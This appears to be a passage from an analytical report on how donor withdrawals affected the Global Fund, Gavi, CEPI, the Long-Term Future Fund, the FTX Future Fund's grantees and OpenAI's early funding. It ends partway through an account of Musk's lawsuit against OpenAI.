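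Under the Global Fund's *GC7 mid-cycle grant adaptations* (2025), the fund sent the new grant amounts to each country's coordinating committee and to the organisations that held the grants, which then had to revise their budgets. More than 200 grants went through this process, and Aidspan reports complaints that it was opaque and left communities out. Kariburyo (2025), who reviewed the cuts for Aidspan, writes that the announcement of the cuts surprised the global health community. The fund's managers also considered cutting their own operating costs and the special grants that sit outside country allocations.

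### Treatment held up better than prevention

The Global Fund asked countries to protect lifesaving services, including treatment for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. Devex's *Global Fund plans to cut $1.4 billion from grants* reports that community organisations worried they would lose out. TimesLIVE's *Aid cuts threaten disease prevention progress, warns Global Fund chief* (2026) summarises the fund's results for 2025, which show a similar split between treatment and prevention.

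| Service | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People on HIV treatment | 25.6M | 26.9M |
| People treated for tuberculosis | about the same as 2025 | 7.4M |
| People using preventive HIV drugs | 1.4M | 1.1M |
| Mosquito nets distributed | 162M | 196M |

The number of people on preventive HIV drugs fell by about a fifth. Mosquito nets are an exception to the pattern, but countries distribute many of them in large campaigns every few years, so one good year is weak evidence that malaria prevention was unaffected by the cuts. The fund's director, Peter Sands, said that prevention programmes had suffered across all three diseases.

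Protecting treatment makes sense in an emergency, because patients who stop taking HIV drugs can become seriously ill and more likely to infect others. Cuts to prevention cause harm later, as more people become infected and need lifelong treatment. Sands said data on infections and deaths would take several more months. Any increases will also be hard to attribute to the Global Fund's cuts, because the United States and other rich countries were reducing their direct aid to the same health services.

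### Smaller allocations for the next three years

The Global Fund's board based the next set of grants on the money it could realistically expect. It allocated $10.78 billion to countries for 2026–2028, compared with $12.7 billion for 2020–2022 and $13.1 billion for 2023–2025, according to Devex's *Global Fund fundraising shortfall hits country allocations*. The new figure is 18% below the previous cycle's original budget but only 8% below what was left after the mid-cycle cut, which accounted for most of the reduction.

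The board set the amount in February 2026, soon after the fund counted $11.9 billion in pledges from 47 donors (Global Fund). It also set aside $260 million for what the fund calls catalytic investments, which include matching money for countries that spend part of their allocation on chosen priorities. Djoko Kamgain (2026) reports in *Global Fund Board's 54th Meeting* that the board knew some of those priorities would go unfunded and, citing sources, that the United States did not support the decision.

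Some of the loss will fall on recipient governments. UA.News, relaying Health Policy Watch, reports that 61 parts of programmes in 35 countries are due to switch from Global Fund grants to domestic funding. In principle, this frees grants for poorer countries. Djoko Kamgain (2026) warns in *Grant Cycle 8* that the fund's new approach could mainly shift risk onto countries and communities, particularly in Africa, unless the fund is open about the trade-offs and adds safeguards.

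### Gavi lost a donor and lowered its target

Gavi faced a shortfall before its 2026–2030 spending period began. At a summit in Brussels on 25 June 2025, it announced more than $9 billion towards a budget of $11.9 billion, according to Gavi (2025). The United States had been among the early pledgers for the period, according to DevelopmentAid's *Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance unveils plans for next 5-year period*. But Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the American health secretary, told the summit in a video message that the country would give nothing more until Gavi had "re-earned the public trust" on vaccine safety. Devex reports that Gavi rejected the accusation that it had neglected safety.

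The United States was Gavi's third-largest donor, and some other large donors cut back as well.

| Donor | Pledge for 2026–2030 | Compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £1.25B | Lower, but still the largest government pledge |
| Gates Foundation | $1.6B | Same |
| European Union and its member countries | more than €2B together | Mixed |
| Spain (included in the row above) | €130M | 30% higher |
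| United States | none at the summit | Withdrew its support |

Norway also reduced its pledge, according to the Center for Global Development's *Mind the Gap*. Seven governments, including Indonesia and Singapore, pledged to Gavi's core programmes for the first time (Gavi). New donors make a fund less dependent on the old ones, but their first pledges are usually small.

A presentation to Gavi's board divides the $9 billion headline total into about $6 billion of new pledges and $3 billion of resources that were already assured (Gavi). Gavi also announced $4.5 billion, not counted in that total, from development banks and similar lenders for countries' health systems. That money may help the countries, but it doesn't replace a donor's grant for vaccines.

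In July 2025 Gavi's board met to address an estimated $3 billion funding gap. It chose to protect the programmes with the greatest effect on health and slow some others (Gavi). It also kept some planned expansions, including a vaccine for pregnant women against RSV, a virus that can be dangerous to babies, according to Devex's *Gavi's board tasked with strategy shift in light of $3B funding gap*. The board later adjusted its plans to fit an expected $10 billion.

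The $9.5 billion that Gavi has since mobilised is 95% of its new $10 billion goal but only 80% of the original $11.9 billion. Most of the loss affected plans for a period that hadn't started, so Gavi had about six months to choose what to cut. The Global Fund, by contrast, had to change budgets that clinics were already using.

### What Gavi has received since

Gavi's board presentation reports signed agreements for $2.9 billion, a little under a third of the $9.5 billion. The amount includes leftover money that Gavi moved from its pool for pandemic vaccines, which softened the loss. Five donors were also finalising about $800 million in pledges to a facility that raises money for Gavi by selling bonds backed by governments' promises to pay over many years. Gavi says it usually turns 80% of pledges into signed agreements within a year, but expects political changes to make that harder this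 time.

The United States partly returned as a donor after the refusal in Kennedy's message. Congress had approved money for Gavi for both 2025 and 2026, but the administration was withholding it. In July 2026 the administration said it would release the $600 million immediately, according to KSL's *Trump administration unfreezes $600 million for Gavi for global vaccine effort*. The United States had refused to make a new pledge, and its continued support depends on Congress approving money and the administration agreeing to spend it. Gavi had still not reached its fundraising target in October 2026, according to allAfrica's *Vaccines Deliver Over U.S.$30 Billion in Economic Benefits for Lower-Income Countries* (2026).

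Gavi also reported record results for 2025, when its programmes immunised more than 73 million children. Because 2025 was the last year of the previous funding period, these results do not show the effects of the shortfall.

### How many lives might the missing money cost?

The Global Fund and Gavi each estimated how many lives they would save if they raised all the money they asked for. The Global Fund's *Eighth Replenishment* page gives up to 23 million, and Gavi's *Summit highlights* gives 8–9 million, along with at least 500 million children immunised.

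Assuming that every dollar saves the same number of lives gives a rough estimate of the loss. The Global Fund is 30% short of its target, which would mean up to 6.8 million fewer lives saved. Gavi's revised plan is 16% smaller than the original, which would mean 1.3–1.4 million fewer.

These figures could easily be too high. Managers try to cut their least effective work first, so the missing 16% of Gavi's budget would probably have saved fewer lives per dollar than the rest. The original estimates also come from fundraising material written to persuade donors. The figures could instead be too low if governments and other donors also cut their spending on the same services, because the funds' remaining money would then achieve less.

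Gavi's estimate also came with a plan for recipient countries to contribute $4 billion over five years, or $800 million a year. In 2025 they paid a record $301 million towards Gavi-supported vaccines. The figures aren't fully comparable, because the $4 billion includes programmes that countries fund entirely themselves. But the plan still includes a large increase in their spending, at a time when they also have to take over some of the Global Fund's work.

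### CEPI has never depended on the United States

CEPI started in 2017 with a target of $1 billion for its first five years (Devex). For 2022–2026 it asked for $3.5 billion, and its March 2022 summit raised just over $1.5 billion (Devex). The Gates Foundation and Wellcome, a British health research foundation, together pledged $300 million. Japan pledged $300 million and the United Kingdom £160 million. CEPI also counted $236 million left over from its work on COVID-19 (Devex). Its chief executive, Richard Hatchett, hoped for more later, because some countries hadn't been ready to pledge and others had pledged for fewer than five years.

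The United States was a minor donor to CEPI that increased its giving before it stopped. It had pledged $150 million over the five years and has paid $217 million since 2020, including $100 million in the 2024 budget year, according to KFF's *The Trump Administration's Foreign Aid Review* (2025). The Trump administration has given CEPI no regular funding, although Congress has continued to approve the money.

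It is unclear whether the United States has left CEPI. KFF found CEPI's contract on a list of terminated American aid awards, but CEPI says it never received a termination notice. CEPI was also absent from the list of 66 international organisations that the United States left in January 2026. The administration then pledged $50 million to CEPI's appeal for research on a strain of Ebola. A fund can't plan its general research around a donor whose support is uncertain and whose emergency money is restricted to one disease.

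CEPI thinks it needs $3.6 billion for its next round, which covers 2027–2031. It had $1.1 billion when it launched its appeal, which came from early German pledges and money carried over from earlier funding by backers such as Gates and Wellcome, according to Devex's *CEPI seeks $2.5B to address health threats, including AI-enabled risks*. In September 2026 Norway pledged about $106 million and the United Kingdom up to £100 million, or $134 million (CEPI (2026)). The British figure in 2022 was £160 million. Ethiopia also promised to continue its support, and the European Union and Singapore have backed the plan.

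### How CEPI narrowed its research

CEPI raised less than half of its 2022 target, but this did not immediately force it to stop projects. In March 2023 its managers were trying to spend money faster (CEPI 2023). Vaccine developers need time to start trials, so early in a funding period a research fund may have too few good projects ready to fund, even if it has too little money for the whole period.

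Three months later the board discussed which projects to favour. It concluded that spreading money over many small grants was less efficient and that managers should concentrate on high-quality investments (CEPI, 2023). Under CEPI's *Terms of Reference* (2025), a management committee makes the individual choices and can rank, select and end projects, or move money between them. Cutting every project equally would be a poor alternative, because a vaccine trial with 80% of the participants it needs may produce no usable answer.

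An independent review finished in September 2024 recommended that CEPI clarify its role and narrow its work. CEPI (2025) only partly accepted this. Its managers argued that a tightly defined role would have made it harder to respond to new outbreaks, citing their recent work on bird flu, Marburg virus and mpox.

CEPI agreed to reconsider how far it should take each vaccine. A vaccine goes through several stages of trials before regulators license it, and the later stages usually cost the most. CEPI can stop paying after a mid-stage trial and look for a company or another funder to continue. It planned to sort its programmes into types so that staff would know early which ones they needed to hand over. This approach keeps more diseases in the portfolio than finishing a few vaccines and dropping the others, but a vaccine can stall if nobody takes it over.

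It is hard to tell how much of this CEPI did because it lacked money. The review recommended a narrower focus partly because CEPI had written its strategy at the height of the pandemic, when its ambitions were very broad and costs were hard to predict. By then CEPI had invested $2.25 billion in its programmes since 2017, including $1.4 billion for COVID-19 and nearly $600 million for its priority diseases and for vaccines against a broad range of coronaviruses.

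An AI safety fund could similarly pay for a new method until researchers have tested it on a small model, then leave the expensive tests to AI companies. This would work best for research that companies want to use. Research that might delay a product would be more likely to stop when the fund stopped paying for it.

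## What happened to the Long-Term Future Fund when its largest donor stepped back?

In August 2023, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) began a planned exit from the Long-Term Future Fund, a pooled fund for AI safety and related work. It was the fund's largest donor, and it replaced its fixed grants with a temporary match. The fund closed three years later. The sums were tiny compared with those at the Global Fund or Gavi, but this is the best-documented planned exit from a pooled AI safety fund, because both sides explained their reasoning publicly and the fund's managers published their calculations.

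The fund made small grants, often to individual researchers working outside universities and companies. It also paid for some work on other catastrophic risks, such as engineered pandemics. It belonged to EA Funds, a group of four funds that the Centre for Effective Altruism started in 2017. Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. EA Funds reports that the fund made more than 820 grants over its lifetime, worth just under $35 million in total. A sister fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund, supports the movement, for example by paying people to organise local groups.

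### Ties of money and staff

In 2022 Open Philanthropy supplied 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money and 84% of the Infrastructure Fund's, according to fund manager Linchuan Zhang (Linch 2023). The money came in large fixed grants. Two in February 2022 gave the funds $7.8 million over two years (Good Ventures, *Effective Altruism Funds*, 2022), and Open Philanthropy later added $4.9 million for the Infrastructure Fund alone. In 2023 it gave another $3.15 million in February and $3.37 million in May, partly for operating costs. It had been paying all of those costs, about $700,000 a year.

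The two organisations also shared people. The chairs of both funds worked for Open Philanthropy and did their fund work as volunteers. Claire Zabel, who supervised them at Open Philanthropy, sat on the board of EA Funds' parent charity and regularly advised Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds.

Parikh thought this closeness affected grants even though Open Philanthropy attached few conditions to its money. Some fund managers believed they should give Open Philanthropy's views more weight than Parikh or the Open Philanthropy employee who evaluated EA Funds thought necessary. In its August 2023 announcement, EA Funds also hoped a more independent fund would make small projects less reliant on one funder and make people more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy. It wanted to be free to fund work that Open Philanthropy thought less promising. Both organisations saw a risk that one's mistakes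 would damage the other's reputation.

Open Philanthropy proposed the first steps toward stepping back after the collapse of the FTX Future Fund left AI safety with fewer large funders. Zabel wrote that Open Philanthropy wanted the funds to depend less on its opinion of them. Separate grantmakers could catch good projects that it missed, but it also wanted to save its money for the projects it thought best. If it matched other donations, the amount it paid would depend on how many other people had looked at the funds and decided to give. Zabel added that nobody should read the match as a strong endorsement.

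Open Philanthropy's exit was unusually considerate. It gave its reasons, kept paying for a while and didn't criticise the funds' grants, so other donors had little cause to take its departure as a bad sign. Parikh still expected that EA Funds would have to spend much more time raising money, would probably have to turn down promising applicants, and would struggle to replace the two chairs, who were stepping down as part of the separation.

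### How much the donors had to give

Open Philanthropy offered $2 for every $1 that others gave over six months, up to $3.5 million per fund. It would not match funders that gave the two funds a combined total of more than $5 million a year, or that seemed to give more than $20 million a year to the wider field. Zabel was concerned that matching them would make the funds more dependent on existing major donors. The offer therefore favoured smaller donors and large ones new to the field.

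Parikh estimated that the Long-Term Future Fund could spend $1 million a month on projects good enough to deserve a grant. Based on recent gifts, about $120,000 a month would come in without a special effort. The two-for-one match would add $240,000, bringing the total to $360,000 and leaving a gap of $640,000 a month. Because the match would also apply to new gifts, donors could close the gap by giving about $213,000 more a month.

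This calculation leaves out the cap on matching. It requires donors to give a total of $333,000 a month, or $2 million over six months, which would cost Open Philanthropy $4 million to match in full. Its $3.5 million would run out once gifts reached $1.75 million, and any further gifts would go unmatched. To reach $6 million, donors would have to give $2.5 million, about three and a half times what Parikh expected from them. Linch later redid the calculation with the cap and $200,000 in operating costs, and asked donors for $2 million on top of the $700,000 that the fund expected anyway.

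The cap mattered less for the Infrastructure Fund, which hoped to spend $800,000 a month, or $4.8 million over six months. Gifts of $1.6 million would bring in $3.2 million in matching money, just under the cap. But to reach that total, donors would have to give about four times the $67,000 a month that the fund expected.

### Where an extra dollar went

Small donors could easily miss a flaw in the old arrangement. Linch explained that an extra dollar raised by EA Funds could lead Open Philanthropy to give a dollar less. Suppose Open Philanthropy wants a fund to have $5 million and fills whatever gap the other donors leave. If they give $2 million, it gives $3 million, and if they give $2.1 million, it gives $2.9 million. The fund has $5 million either way, and the extra $100,000 in effect pays for one of Open Philanthropy's other projects. This is the complete crowding out of the economists'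 model, except that here the small donors' gifts displace the large donor's.

The table compares this with the match, taking the case where Open Philanthropy had previously reduced its grant by the full dollar.

| One more dollar from a small donor | Change in the fund | Change in Open Philanthropy's other grants |
|---|---|---|
| Under fixed grants | $0 | +$1 |
| While the match was open | +$3 | −$2 |
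| After the match was full | +$1 | $0 |

The changes in each row add up to one dollar, the donor's own. The match brought no new money into the field, since Zabel said Open Philanthropy would otherwise probably have spent its share on other grants of the same general kind. But it let small donors decide where some of Open Philanthropy's money went. Donors who trusted the fund's managers more than Open Philanthropy's staff therefore had a good reason to give while the match lasted, while those who trusted both equally gained nothing from it.

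Fixed grants had also protected the fund when small donors dropped out, because Open Philanthropy could replace each lost dollar. Under the match, each lost dollar cost the fund three dollars.

### The same offer to two funds

By 13 September 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund had about $1.1 million in gifts and firm promises, more than Parikh had expected over the whole six months. Donors had filled its match by 21 December, according to EA Funds. The Infrastructure Fund had earned only $1.3 million of its $3.5 million by then, and EA Funds did not expect it to earn the rest before the offer ended in January.

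| | Long-Term Future Fund | Infrastructure Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 2022 money from Open Philanthropy | 40% | 84% |
| Gifts expected over six months | $0.72M | $0.40M |
| Gifts needed to meet the spending plan | $2.5M | $1.6M |
| Matched gifts by 21 December | about $1.75M | about $0.65M |
| Match earned by 21 December | $3.5M | $1.3M |

Both funds raised more than expected, but the one that had depended less on its anchor donor did much better. One possible explanation is that a fund with many existing donors has more people to ask. The funds' subjects probably mattered too, because Linch was recommending the Long-Term Future Fund to donors who cared most about AI safety. Two funds are too few to separate these explanations.

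It is also hard to say how much of the response was due to the match, because donors heard about the match and the funding gap at the same time. In Huck and Rasul's experiment, some operagoers heard about a large gift without a match, but here no group of donors heard only about the gap. Linch thought some regular donors had brought their gifts forward because the need was urgent. Such gifts fill a match quickly and leave less for the following year.

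The match briefly made the Long-Term Future Fund more reliant on Open Philanthropy, which paid two thirds of every matched dollar, compared with 40% of the fund's money in 2022. The main loss of money came after the match ended. Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds* (2023) records two grants to EA Funds, totalling $5.03 million, that Open Philanthropy approved in December 2023. That is slightly more than the $4.8 million the two matches had earned by then, and some of it was for operating costs.

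The fund raised its standard for approving grants several times until about September 2023, then lowered it to roughly its early 2023 level, according to Zhang, Parikh and colleagues. In the eleven months to March 2024, it accepted about 19% of applications and paid out $5.36 million, an average of about half the $1 million a month that Parikh thought it could use well.

### From $12 million a year to $1.2 million

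| Period | Paid out | Grants |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $12M | no figure |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | $5.4M | 141 |
| 2024 | $5–6M | 100–200 |
| 2025 | $1.2M | 20 |
| 2026, incomplete | $0.7–1.5M | 13–18 |

The first row comes from Linch and the second from Zhang and colleagues. Manifund compiled the others, mostly from the public grants database. The sources don't always agree. For example, Parikh once put the 2022 total at about $10 million. EA Funds' *Payouts* warns that its 2024 figures may be incomplete. EA Funds also adds some grants to the database late, and the 2026 total more than doubled in two weeks when EA Funds added seven old ones. Some grantees ask for no public report, and in the year to March 2024 they received about a tenth of the money. None of these problems is big enough to explain the drop in 2025.

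Other donors caused most of the first fall, between 2022 and 2023, by cutting their giving far more sharply than Open Philanthropy did. If the fund took in about as much as it paid out in 2022, they gave roughly $7 million that year. By mid-2023, before the match began, they were giving at a rate of about $1.4 million a year, some 80% less. EA Funds blamed lower technology share prices and cryptocurrency values. Linch also blamed the collapse of FTX, which left many other organisations looking for money at the same time.

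By late 2024, a Long-Term Future Fund manager was defending a much smaller ambition. *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* argued that the fund needed well over $1 million a year to do its job, because $1 million pays for only about ten people to work for a year. In 2025, the fund paid out barely more than $1 million.

By April 2025, Open Philanthropy had stopped paying for the funds' grants and supported only their operations, according to Caleb, Zach and Oscar in *EA Funds and CEA are merging*. Open Philanthropy (2025) lists $602,000 for operations. EA Funds was then rejoining the Centre for Effective Altruism, from which it had separated in 2020, and the merger kept it from processing new grants for two months in the summer. At the previous year's pace, two months of grants would have been about $0.9 million, so the pause explains less than a quarter of the fall of around $4 million.

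Donation figures would show how much of the rest was due to a lack of money, but they are scarcer than grant figures. In 2023 EA Funds had no public record of everything it received, and its dashboard left out institutional donors. The closing balance gives some idea of how much money was available. The fund had about $3.7 million left in August 2026, after paying out between $1.9 million and $2.7 million since January 2025, so its savings and new gifts came to about $5.6–6.4 million over those twenty months. Spending all of it would have allowed grants of about $3.4–3.8 million a year.

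That is well below the $5–6 million of 2024, so a shortage of money probably explains part of the decline. But the fund paid out less than half of what it had. Its managers may have been saving in case donations fell sharply, though they were unlikely to need three years of grants in reserve.

### Did the exit cause the closure?

In August 2026 the managers decided to step down and close the fund. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives their reasons, which do not include a lack of money. Parikh, who wrote the post, said other managers might disagree with parts of it.

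One reason was that other funders had arrived. The fund had few competitors in 2017, but by 2026 several grantmakers were running large programmes for technical research, policy work and people changing careers. BlueDot Impact alone had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, almost all of them that year. Its growth is partly connected to the exit, because Coefficient Giving, the fund's anchor donor, is a major backer of BlueDot and transferred a programme for career changers to it in September 2026. The donor was again funding small AI safety grants, now through BlueDot, so applicants lost less than the fund did.

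Parikh also said that the most exciting grants often went to individuals, for-profit companies or projects close to politics, and created legal and reputational risks for the Centre. Over time Parikh started to avoid proposals that the Centre would find hard to handle. The problem may have worsened after the merger, but it can't have been entirely new, since Caleb and colleagues said that the Centre's grant review would resemble the one EA Funds already had.

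The managers also had other work they thought more useful. Oliver Habryka, one of them, had just launched Lightcone Commons. Their departure partly reflected a disagreement with the Centre about how to run a fund. Parikh believed that people who spend most of their time on research or running organisations judge grants better than full-time grantmakers do. But four months before the closure, EA Funds said that each fund needed full-time leadership and that it was already hiring a new head for the Long-Term Future Fund, who would probably rename it.

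The EA Infrastructure Fund's experience suggests that losing an anchor donor is not enough to close a fund. It had depended on Open Philanthropy twice as heavily as the Long-Term Future Fund had, and it never came close to filling its match by December 2023, yet it is still open. When Open Philanthropy withdrew, the Infrastructure Fund lost grants and also received applications from established projects that Open Philanthropy no longer supported. In May 2025 it reported that money had become a constraint again. Even so, it had made 34 grants by the time of a 2025 update (EA Infrastructure Fund, 2025), while the Long-Term Future Fund made 20 in the whole year.

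When Linch joined the Long-Term Future Fund in January 2022, long before the exit, there were also serious discussions about shutting it down and having another organisation take over its work. Open Philanthropy made its two-year grant to the funds the following month.

The evidence for an indirect effect is stronger. Open Philanthropy's money had let EA Funds neglect fundraising, and in 2023 Parikh estimated that the team spent about 100 times as much time evaluating grants as raising money. In the separation, the fund lost its volunteer chair as well as its steadiest income. It then needed new donors and new managers at the same time, and had little experience of finding either. By April 2026 EA Funds had admitted that its fundraising had been too limited and that some applicants had waited too long for decisions.

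The Animal Welfare Fund, another of EA Funds' four funds, went from raising about $3 million a year to $10 million in just over a year after it appointed full-time leadership. It had a different cause and donors, so the Long-Term Future Fund might not have done as well with a full-time head in 2023. Still, the contrast fits the view that the Long-Term Future Fund ran short of staff time before it ran out of money. The donor's exit probably made the fund smaller and harder to run, but its managers closed it for other reasons.

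### The Transformative AI Fund

EA Funds opened the Transformative AI Fund on the day it announced the closure. It chose a new name because the old fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and Parikh thought a new team should earn its own reputation. Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, runs the new fund full time, and Parikh advises it.

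The new fund concentrates on technical safety research and AI governance, and covers biological and nuclear risks only where they involve AI. Most of its grants will be below $150,000, and it expects few above $300,000. According to EA Funds, a first grant of $25,000 can decide whether a project is tried at all, and many large funders don't make grants that small. EA Funds expects much more philanthropic money to reach AI safety soon and wants to help start the organisations that could spend it.

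The old managers kept about $2.8 million of the remaining balance for existing applicants and similar projects, mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, where they could still influence the choices. The other $0.9 million or so went to the new fund as a starting grant, so that it could begin work before raising money. Under the 2023 plan, that amount would have lasted less than a month, and the new fund is seeking much more. As of 1 November 2026, none of its grants had appeared in the public database, which had no third-quarter entries from any of EA Funds' funds. The new fund has promised its first report before the end of the year.

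Closing a fund also disrupts how small donors give to it. Giving What We Can, a platform that recommends places to donate, had relied since 2023 on two evaluators for its Risks and Resilience Fund: the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, which is also closing (*Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, 2026). Giving What We Can decided that its assessment of the old fund could not carry over to a new team. It approached eight possible evaluators, but only one, a fund for nuclear weapons policy, was ready for assessment. That fund may receive some of the money donated since October 2026. The rest will wait until assessments finish in early 2027.

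## What happened when private backers of AI safety work stopped paying?

Open Philanthropy announced and explained its withdrawal from the Long-Term Future Fund, and offered a temporary match to soften the loss. The FTX Future Fund collapsed within days in November 2022 with no such help for its grantees, some of whom later had to return money they had already received. OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit in 2015, lost its best-known donor more slowly. It announced $1 billion in pledges, received about 13% of that in gifts over five years, and turned to investors.

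Neither the Future Fund nor OpenAI was strictly a pooled fund. The Future Fund spent money from one business empire, and OpenAI did its own research instead of making grants. OpenAI's work also went well beyond safety, although its founders agreed at the start that safety should be a top requirement. But both relied on the fortunes of a few people, as most large AI safety funders still do.

### What the Future Fund promised and paid

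Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which was once worth $32 billion, gave money away through a foundation. The foundation launched the Future Fund in February 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects. The fund planned to distribute $100 million to $1 billion that year, according to EA Forum's *Future Fund*.

The Future Fund planned to give quickly. It described its main aim for 2022 as testing new ways to give, including an open call for applications and a regranting programme, in which outsiders commit a funder's money on their own judgement. By 1 September its staff had committed more than $160 million and its regrantors more than $50 million, according to ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022). The Long-Term Future Fund paid out $12 million in all of 2022.

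Much of the $210 million that the Future Fund committed probably never reached anyone. According to the EA Forum entry, the fund made grants worth around $100 million. If that figure counts payments, about $110 million, a little over half of the total, went unpaid. The exact amount is unknown because the staff resigned without publishing a final account and the commitments included investments as well as grants.

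*How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*, which relies on reporting by The New York Times, puts the fund's money for AI safety at $30 million, about a seventh of the September total. It also reports that FTX and its executives had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI organisations. Of that, $500 million was an investment in Anthropic, then a young AI company. The other organisations shared roughly $30 million, a little over $400,000 each on average.

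Which grants count as AI safety is a matter of judgement. *ftx grants*, a list of individual awards, includes $5 million for Ought, a group building a research assistant called Elicit. The fund justified the award partly by saying the work could help people supervise AI systems. The list also includes $490,000 for a summer programme on machine learning safety and $1 million for the Federation of American Scientists to employ two people for three years on AI policy and high-skill immigration.

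On Thursday 10 November 2022 the FTX Future Fund's whole team resigned, warning in an open letter that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments (Fortune, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, 2022). FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, when the Federation's three-year grant was less than four months old. If the fund was paying the grant in yearly instalments, two thirds of the money was still unpaid.

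The resignation also removed the people who knew why each project had won its grant, so a funder that wanted to rescue a project first had to investigate it again.

### Claims on money already spent

When a government stops paying into an international fund, the fund generally keeps what it has already received, but grantees of a bankrupt donor may have to return their grants. American bankruptcy law lets the people winding up a failed company reclaim certain payments from the two years before it failed, and state laws can reach further back. Someone who sold the company something at a fair price in good faith has a defence. A charity that accepted a donation in good faith is in a much weaker position because it gave the company nothing in return.

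Suppose a small research group received $200,000 in June and had spent $120,000 of it on salaries by November. If an ordinary donor leaves, the group loses future payments but still has $80,000. If the donor goes bankrupt, the group may owe the full $200,000 and have only $80,000 to pay it with. It also can't safely spend that $80,000 until it knows whether anyone will ask for it back.

Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and EA Funds, announced in December 2023 that it would pay the FTX estate about $27 million, the full amount it had received from FTX in 2022. It had to use other donors' gifts to cover whatever it had already spent. The estate's lawyers also went to court for information about $6.5 million that the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, had received from FTX. The Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, volunteered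 to return a $1.25 million grant because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors.

Anthropic kept its money because FTX had bought shares, which the estate could sell to someone else. The estate sold them in 2024 for more than $1.3 billion. The clawbacks therefore threatened Anthropic's finances less than those of the other recipients, although it had received by far the most money.

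### How the loss spread to other organisations

Open Philanthropy invited applications from people whose FTX grants had fallen through, and Nonlinear, a small AI safety nonprofit, offered small bridging grants. Open Philanthropy also paused most of its new commitments to work on long-term risks until it settled on a higher standard for grants in early 2023, which affected applicants who had never dealt with FTX.

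Suppose two funders have $10 million each, and each receives 20 applications for $1 million and approves the best ten. Then one funder collapses and its 20 applicants move to the other, which now has 40 applications and the same $10 million. If the two sets of applicants are equally strong, the surviving funder approves about five from each. Ten projects that would have been funded no longer are, and about five of them never applied to the funder that collapsed.

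Emergency grants increase total funding only if they come from new money. If the remaining funder has $10 million and sets aside $2 million for projects that lost their backers, it has only $8 million for everyone else.

The Long-Term Future Fund raised its standard for grants several times in 2023, partly because so many organisations were looking for money at once. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, wrote in July that grantmakers had recently gone from complaining of too few good projects to complaining of too little money, though he was relying mostly on word of mouth. Lightspeed Grants, a new programme, received roughly 600 applications for about $5 million, or about $8,000 per application.

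FTX was one of several causes of the shortfall. Other donors had lost money as share prices and cryptocurrencies fell. The field had also grown, from perhaps 20 full-time technical researchers at the end of 2016 to about 300 by September 2022, so demand for grants would have risen anyway. Open Philanthropy planned to increase its total giving slightly in 2023, from $650 million to $700 million. But in September 2023 only one of its grantmakers worked mainly on technical AI safety, so part of the problem was a shortage of people to assess the applicants FTX had left without funding.

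### OpenAI's $1 billion

OpenAI announced in December 2015 that its donors had committed $1 billion. In an email the month before, which OpenAI published in 2024, Elon Musk urged his co-founders to announce that sum and offered to cover whatever other donors did not provide. OpenAI (2025), in a court filing based on its tax returns, reports that it received about $133.2 million in charitable contributions from 2016 to 2020. Taken literally, Musk's offer would have cost him about $867 million more.

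Musk gave about $38 million, or 29% of the total, according to FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 ruling in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Of this, $12.7 million paid for office space, and most of the rest came in quarterly payments of $5 million. Musk has claimed to have given more than $44 million in cash, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. That would be a third of the total.

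According to the court's account, Elon Musk stopped donating to OpenAI in stages. By 2017 the founders worried that advanced AI would need far more capital than donations could supply. Three of them, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, appeared to favour a for-profit affiliate. Musk suggested attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, "as its cash cow". On 20 September 2017 he emailed the others that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying, because he might otherwise be funding a startup for free.

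Altman and Brockman assured Musk that they wanted to keep the nonprofit, but he stopped his quarterly payments. He resigned from the board in February 2018 but kept paying for the offices until September 2020, which cost him just under $10 million more. OpenAI had about three years between his first threat and his last payment.

Losing Musk's money doesn't explain the turn to investors very well. At the old rate Musk would have given $60 million from 2018 to 2020, and the founders thought they needed far more. His departure also removed the founder who most objected to a for-profit company he didn't control. In private notes from 2017, Brockman called the moment the only chance to "get out from Elon".

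### The turn to investors

In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which capped investors' returns and would give anything above the caps to the nonprofit. OpenAI moved all its staff and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the new company, according to testimony that the court cites. Four months later Microsoft invested $1 billion, as much as the founding donors had promised together.

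| Microsoft's investment | Amount | Most it could receive | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1B | $20B | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2B | $12B | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10B | $60B, rising 20% a year from 2025 | 6 at first |

The caps would matter only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history. Investors as a group had to receive more than $250 billion before the nonprofit shared in the remaining returns. A cap that rises by 20% a year doubles about every four years.

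Investors also wanted other things in return. In 2016 Microsoft gave OpenAI cheap computing power in exchange for being named as a sponsor. Under the 2019 agreement, Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive supplier of cloud computing and could sell one of OpenAI's models exclusively for a year, during which OpenAI could not release that model openly. The founders had said in 2015 that they would seek to open-source their technology when applicable.

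### Musk's case against OpenAI

Musk sued in August 2024, arguing that OpenAI had accepted his gifts on the condition that it remain an open-source nonprofit. Brockman's notes are the best evidence for his side. In November 2017, more than six weeks after Altman had assured Musk that he supported the nonprofit, Brockman wrote that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because that would be a lie if they converted three months later. He also thought it would be wrong to convert without Musk.

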